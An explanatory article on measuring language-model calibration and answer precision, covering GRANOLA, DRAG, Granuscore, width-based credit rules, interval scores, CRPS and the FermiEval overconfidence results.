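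When people's 95% intervals contain the truth less than 95% of the time, the usual explanation is overconfidence. Yaniv and Foster argue instead that people answer as they would in conversation, where a very wide range is of little use. An essay by Mandelkern and a co-author similarly argues that people's guesses balance accuracy against informativeness. But the researchers explicitly told participants to aim for 95%, so the participants at least failed to follow instructions. We can't tell from how often the intervals contain the truth whether people overestimated their knowledge or gave narrow ranges because they seemed more helpful. The same doubt applies to language models that give narrow intervals.

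When people know very little, they may have no answer that is both informative and likely to be right. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave an informative answer they had little confidence in, but could avoid having to choose between the two goals by saying "don't know" if that was an option. If models behave similarly, a benchmark that discourages "I don't know" will receive more answers that are too precise.

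### GRANOLA: reference answers from fine to coarse

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced a scoring method called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". Each question has a list of reference answers, ordered from most to least precise. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England".

To build the lists, Yona and colleagues started from an existing set of factual questions with one answer each. They took short descriptions of each question's subject and answer from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They then prompted Google's PaLM 2-L model to use these descriptions to write coarser versions of the answer, and to stop before the versions became trivial, such as "a writer" for a question about who wrote a book. The resulting benchmark, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 reference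 answers each.

The researchers checked 124 of the questions by hand. All of the generated answers were correct, but 6% of the examples included a trivial answer and 9% had answers in the wrong order. In one list, for the owner of a stadium, "a public university" came before the more precise "a public university in Utah".

The grader compares a model's answer with the list, starting from the finest reference, and stops at the first match. If the match is at level i, the two scores are:

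accuracy = 1

informativeness = e^(−λ × (i − 1))

An answer that matches nothing scores zero for both accuracy and informativeness. The parameter λ sets how quickly the informativeness credit falls from one level to the next. If λ is 0.5, the first three levels are worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37. An answer of "I don't know" scores zero for informativeness and does not count towards accuracy.

With ordinary decoding, always picking the most likely next token, PaLM 2-L matched the original reference on 49.5% of the questions. Another 5.6% of its answers matched only a coarser reference, so GRANOLA raises accuracy to 55.1%. If confidence stayed the same, the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink by 5.6 points. The effect is small because the model rarely gave a coarse answer and usually supplied a precise detail even when the detail was wrong.

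A grader that measures similarity of meaning would have missed most of these coarse answers. On one such measure, their average similarity to the original reference was 0.28, compared with 0.26 for wrong answers and 0.83 for answers that matched the reference.

### Coarser answers when the samples disagree

Yona and colleagues also proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), a method for making models answer less precisely when unsure. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. A language model then reads the answers and writes the most specific statement consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. DRAG would reduce these to "1958", which is correct.

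PaLM 2-M, a smaller model, answered 50% of the questions wrong with ordinary decoding. Letting it say "I don't know" reduced this to about 36%, and so did DRAG. But when allowed to abstain, the model declined to answer about 20% of the questions and gave a coarse correct answer to about 5%, while with DRAG it declined 7% and gave a coarse correct answer to 20%.

DRAG was especially helpful on obscure subjects. The share of answers that matched the original reference fell steeply as subjects became less well known, while accuracy under GRANOLA levelled off. This suggests that the model contained some information about these subjects, but not the details. Yona and colleagues caution that coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model might answer "Russia" because a person's name sounds Russian. Such guesses matter less for calibration than for a test of knowledge, because a guess is well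 calibrated if the model's confidence in it matches its chance of being right.

The samples also provide a confidence value for each level of precision. If a benchmark used answer frequency as confidence, the same responses in the Bils example would give a confidence of one in three for each date and 100% for the year.

### Measuring precision without reference answers

GRANOLA works only if each question has an ordered list of reference answers. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that needs only the text. One model represents words and phrases as points in a space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones farther out. A second model, trained on GRANOLA-EQ, combines the distance from the centre with comparisons to 999 fixed reference points to produce a score from 0 to 100, where higher means less specific. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego"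 scores 29, and "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55.

Granuscore correctly ordered 89% of pairs from the same GRANOLA-EQ list, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini. Granuscore's accuracy fell to 84% on pairs from different lists, which are harder because there is no obvious way to decide whether "skateboarder" is more precise than "California".

Granuscore did less well in a later comparison with human judgments of whole answers. For *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026), two people compared pairs of answers from four language models. On the 162 pairs that people could rank by precision or judged equally precise, Granuscore agreed with them 58% of the time. Counting words agreed 64% of the time, and a language model used as a judge agreed 75% of the time. Granuscore measures only precision, so it can't replace a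 check of whether the answer is right.

### How much is a year worth?

The designer of a metric has to decide how much credit each level gets. In GRANOLA, the credit depends on the number of levels in the list, which varies by question. In two examples from Yona and colleagues, the references for one person are "Friedrich Hayek" and "an economist", while those for another are "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright". If λ is 0.5, "an economist" earns 0.61 and "a playwright" earns 0.37, although the two answers are about equally vague.

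Ellinger and Groh derive the credit from the width of the answer instead. For dates, they treat a range of 1,000 years as worthless and an exact day as worth 1:

credit = log(1,000 ÷ width in years) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ width of a day in years)

This gives 0.73 for a month, 0.54 for a year, 0.36 for a decade and 0.18 for a century. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extend the idea to other facts by counting how many entries in Wikidata fit a description:

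information = 1 − log(entries that fit) ÷ log(all entries of that type)

Wikidata listed about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has a weight of 0.39 and "born in England" a weight of 0.28. The counts depend on whom Wikidata's contributors chose to include, so any gaps in its coverage affect the weights.

The choice of weights can change which answer is best. Suppose a model is 30% sure of the day someone was born, 45% sure of the month and 80% sure of the year. The table shows its expected score for an answer at each level, with the best score under each rule in bold.

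| Answer | Confidence | GRANOLA, λ = 0.5 | Credit by width, no penalty | Credit by width, −1 for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 30% | **0.30** | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Month | 45% | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Year | 80% | 0.29 | **0.43** | 0.23 |
| Decade | 95% | 0.21 | 0.34 | **0.29** |
| Century | 99% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

To score best, the same well-calibrated model should answer with a day under the first rule, a year under the second and a decade under the third. If it always does so, its accuracy on such questions will be 30%, 80% or 95%, respectively. If a benchmark doesn't disclose its weights, the model can only guess which level of precision will score best.

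### A test on newer models

Ellinger and Groh used the third rule to test four recent open models on the dates and places of birth and death of prominent people. They compared ordinary answers and DRAG with two alternatives.

The first alternative reduces any date more precise than a fixed level, such as the year, to that level. For each model, they chose the level that scored best on the test, which gives fixed coarsening an advantage in the comparison. The second alternative trains the model to choose the level itself. For each training question, they sampled 20 responses, found the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared, and trained the model to give that value. If there was no such value at any level, they trained it to say "I don't know".

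The table shows accuracy on dates, followed by the average score multiplied by 100.

| Model | Ordinary answers | DRAG | Fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14%, −74 | 9%, −36 | 87%, 3 | 56%, 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38%, −24 | 23%, −33 | 75%, 15 | 70%, 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61%, 20 | 71%, 36 | 84%, 29 | 70%, 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50%, −3 | 63%, 20 | 83%, 30 | 63%, 16 |

Many of the wrong dates contained the right year. Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raised its accuracy by 36 points without adding any knowledge. If its stated confidence stayed the same, its measured overconfidence would also fall by 36 points. The study did not collect stated confidence, so the drop in overconfidence is a calculation, not one of its results.

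DRAG helped the two larger models on dates but lowered the accuracy of the two smaller ones. The smallest model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the answers. Training gave better results than a fixed level for Ministral and Qwen, almost the same results for LFM and worse results for Gemma.

These conclusions depend on the penalty for errors. Training raised Qwen's score on dates from 20 to 38 when wrong answers scored −1, but lowered it from 59 to 57 when they scored zero. The trained model made fewer errors but earned slightly less credit for its correct answers.

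Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. All 20 of Gemma's sampled responses gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893. A benchmark based on answer frequency would record 100% confidence in the wrong year, and nothing would prompt DRAG to give a coarser answer.

### Scoring a range

On a numerical question, a model can choose how precise to be by answering with a range. The simplest test of these ranges is coverage, the share that contain the true value. For 95% intervals, coverage should be 95%. But a model could achieve exactly that with useless answers, by giving an absurdly wide range for 19 out of 20 questions and an obviously wrong one for the last.

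The interval score, also called the Winkler score, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. For a range from L to U, the formula is:

interval score = (U − L) + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses the true value

Here α is the stated chance that the true value lies outside the range, so it is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value, and a lower score is better.

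An honest forecaster gets the best expected score. Raising the upper end of the range by one unit always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2 ÷ α whenever the true value lies above the range. These changes cancel out on average when the chance of a value above the range is α ÷ 2. The same holds for the lower end, so the best 95% interval (α = 0.05) leaves a 2.5% chance on each side.

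The next table shows the score for three estimates of UN membership, where the true value is 159. The last column shows a score for whole distributions, which is explained below.

| Estimate | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140–150 | 100 | 190 | 370 | 1,810 | 12.3 |
| 120–180 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 6.4 |
| 50–300 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 21.9 |

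The narrow range that misses scores better than the very wide one if both are 80% or 90% intervals, which fits the preference of Yaniv and Foster's participants. It scores worse if they are 95% or 99% intervals, because a miss is a more serious failure at higher stated confidence. The two score equally at a stated confidence of 92.5%. A moderately wide range that contains the truth scores better than both in every column.

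### Scoring a whole distribution

If a model provides a full probability distribution, as bots do on Metaculus, evaluators can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or lower. H(x) is 1 if the outcome was x or lower and 0 if it wasn't. The squared difference between them is the Brier score for a yes-or-no question with a threshold at x. The integral adds up these scores for every possible threshold, so the CRPS avoids the problem with ForecastBench's numeric questions, where a single threshold can fail to show that a distribution is too narrow. If a model puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

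The CRPS values in the table are based on probability spread evenly over each estimate's range. For 140–150, the integral is 10 ÷ 3 inside the range plus 9 for the distance from 150 to 159, or about 12.3.

CRPS is less sensitive to overconfidence than the interval score. The next table shows the expected scores when the model's forecasts are too narrow, the right width or too wide. The outcomes follow a bell curve centered on the model's best estimate, with a standard deviation of 10.

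| Standard deviation of forecast | Coverage of 90% intervals | CRPS | Score of 90% intervals | Score of 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 6.1 | 63 | 213 |
| 10 | 90% | 5.6 | 41 | 58 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 6.6 | 66 | 103 |

Halving the forecast's width worsens the CRPS by only 8% but nearly quadruples the score of the 99% intervals. A model with a good CRPS can therefore still be badly overconfident about extreme outcomes. Both scores are also in the units of the question, so an average over populations and building heights would depend almost entirely on the populations unless evaluators rescale the answers first.

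### FermiEval: 99% intervals that contain the truth 65% of the time

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models' intervals on estimation problems from Science Olympiad, a student competition. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has a test set of 500 questions. One question in the benchmark is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The reference answer is the nearest power of ten, here 10¹³. The prompt specifies a probability, and the model gives two whole-number exponents, L and U, such that the range from 10^L to 10^U should contain the answer with that probability.

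The main models were small commercial ones, now old, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, their 99% intervals contained the reference answer about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence barely changed how often the intervals contained the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 63% when the requested confidence was 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Rounding to powers of ten can't explain the result, because it makes the scoring more lenient. Suppose the true value is 12,000 and the model's range is 1,000 to 10,000. The range misses the true value, but the reference rounds to 10,000, so the answer counts as covered. If the references are rounded correctly, a range that contains the true value can't be marked as a miss. Some references may be wrong, since many are themselves estimates, such as the total weight of all the ants on Earth. But if the models were well calibrated at 99%,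 about a third of the references would have to be wrong by enough to fall outside the intervals.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only a random slice of the possibilities each time it answers. If the slice contains 65% of the probability, even the model's widest interval can't cover more than 65%. This hypothesis would explain why coverage stays flat, but the preference for informative answers that Yaniv and Foster describe could have a similar effect.

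The researchers also corrected the intervals using questions with known answers. They measured how far each answer lay outside its interval, then widened all new intervals by the same margin, large enough to reach the target coverage. For the 99% intervals, this brought coverage close to 99% and lowered the average interval score from 293 to 119. The correction works on average over all questions but doesn't improve the model's ability to identify its least reliable estimates.

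### Can a model score well by being vague?

Scoring answers on accuracy alone strongly rewards vagueness. In Ellinger and Groh's test, reducing LFM's dates to the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%. If the model stated 90% confidence throughout, its overconfidence would fall from 76 percentage points to 3. The score that accounts for precision is much harder to exploit, because a correct century adds only 0.18 and an error subtracts 1. On that score, LFM's average rose to only 0.03, barely better than answering "I don't know" every time.

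A scoring rule can fail if it uses precision only to break ties between correct answers. Ellinger and Groh compared models' answers with generic ones, such as that a book "was written by an author". Their rule ranked any correct answer above a wrong answer or an abstention, and ranked the more precise of two correct answers higher. The generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, with or without training. Under this rule, a model that gives only generic answers, which require no specific knowledge, can beat one that often names the right author.

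GRANOLA excludes trivial answers from its lists, but someone has to decide what counts as trivial. The answer "a novelist" might be useless to a reader who asked who wrote a novel, but informative to one who didn't know whether the book was fiction.

### Do users want the coarse answer?

Goren and colleagues tested coarsening on longer texts. Their method, Selective Abstraction, splits a response into individual claims and makes the uncertain ones more general. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) takes a similar approach and also finds that models become more accurate as their claims become less specific.

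According to Goren and colleagues, both people and language models generally preferred the revised responses to the originals, though the margin depended on the model. But a revised response can say very little. In one biography of the film director George Cukor, the strictest setting lowered the share of unsupported claims from 70% to 17% but kept only 18% of the information. One remaining sentence was "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

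Ellinger and Groh's comparison of trained and untrained models is weaker evidence of what users want, because they did not ask anyone which answer a reader would prefer. Human annotators judged correctness and precision, and a fixed rule then turned those judgments into preferences.

The right level of precision depends on the reader's purpose and the wording of the question, as it does with rounded numbers. Partial credit is easier to justify when the question doesn't specify how precise the answer should be.

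### Asking for confidence at each level

A benchmark can ask for confidence at several levels of precision instead of choosing one. It might ask for a date of birth and then for separate probabilities that the day, the month and the year are right. For numbers, the levels would be tolerances, such as 1%, 5% and 10%.

The table shows why separate confidence values are useful. Two models each answer 100 questions with a full date, and both get the day right 40% of the time, the month and year right 50%, and the year right 80%. When prompted for a single confidence value, both give 80%. Their separate values show that this 80% refers to something different for each model.

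| Level | Share right | Model A's confidence | Model A's gap | Model B's confidence | Model B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 40% | 40% | 0 | 80% | +40 |
| Month | 50% | 50% | 0 | 82% | +32 |
| Year | 80% | 80% | 0 | 85% | +5 |

If each model gave a single confidence value, a strict grader would find both 40 points overconfident, and a grader that accepts the right year would find both perfectly calibrated. Separate values for each level of precision show that Model A's confidence reflects the limits of its knowledge and Model B's doesn't. They also let researchers re-score the answers at each level against the confidence stated for that level.

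Goren and colleagues have the model write increasingly general versions of each uncertain claim and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each version. They then keep the most specific version whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, this lowered the average error rate at the same amount of retained information by 10% to 36%, depending on the model and the benchmark. The largest reduction was for GPT-5.2 on biographies. The result shows that the confidence values are useful for choosing how specific a claim should be, but not that claims with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

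The prompt also included an instruction to give more general statements higher confidence. Values that rise from the day to the year may therefore show only that the model followed this instruction. A stricter test would be to ask about each level in a separate conversation and check whether confidence still rises as the answers become more general.

Asking for several confidence values has other drawbacks. It makes the prompt longer and might change the model's answer. As with several thresholds for one forecast, the results aren't independent, because a wrong year makes the full date wrong. But it can also reveal some errors without grading. If a model assigns 60% confidence to a full date but only 50% to the year, the two values are inconsistent whatever the correct date is.
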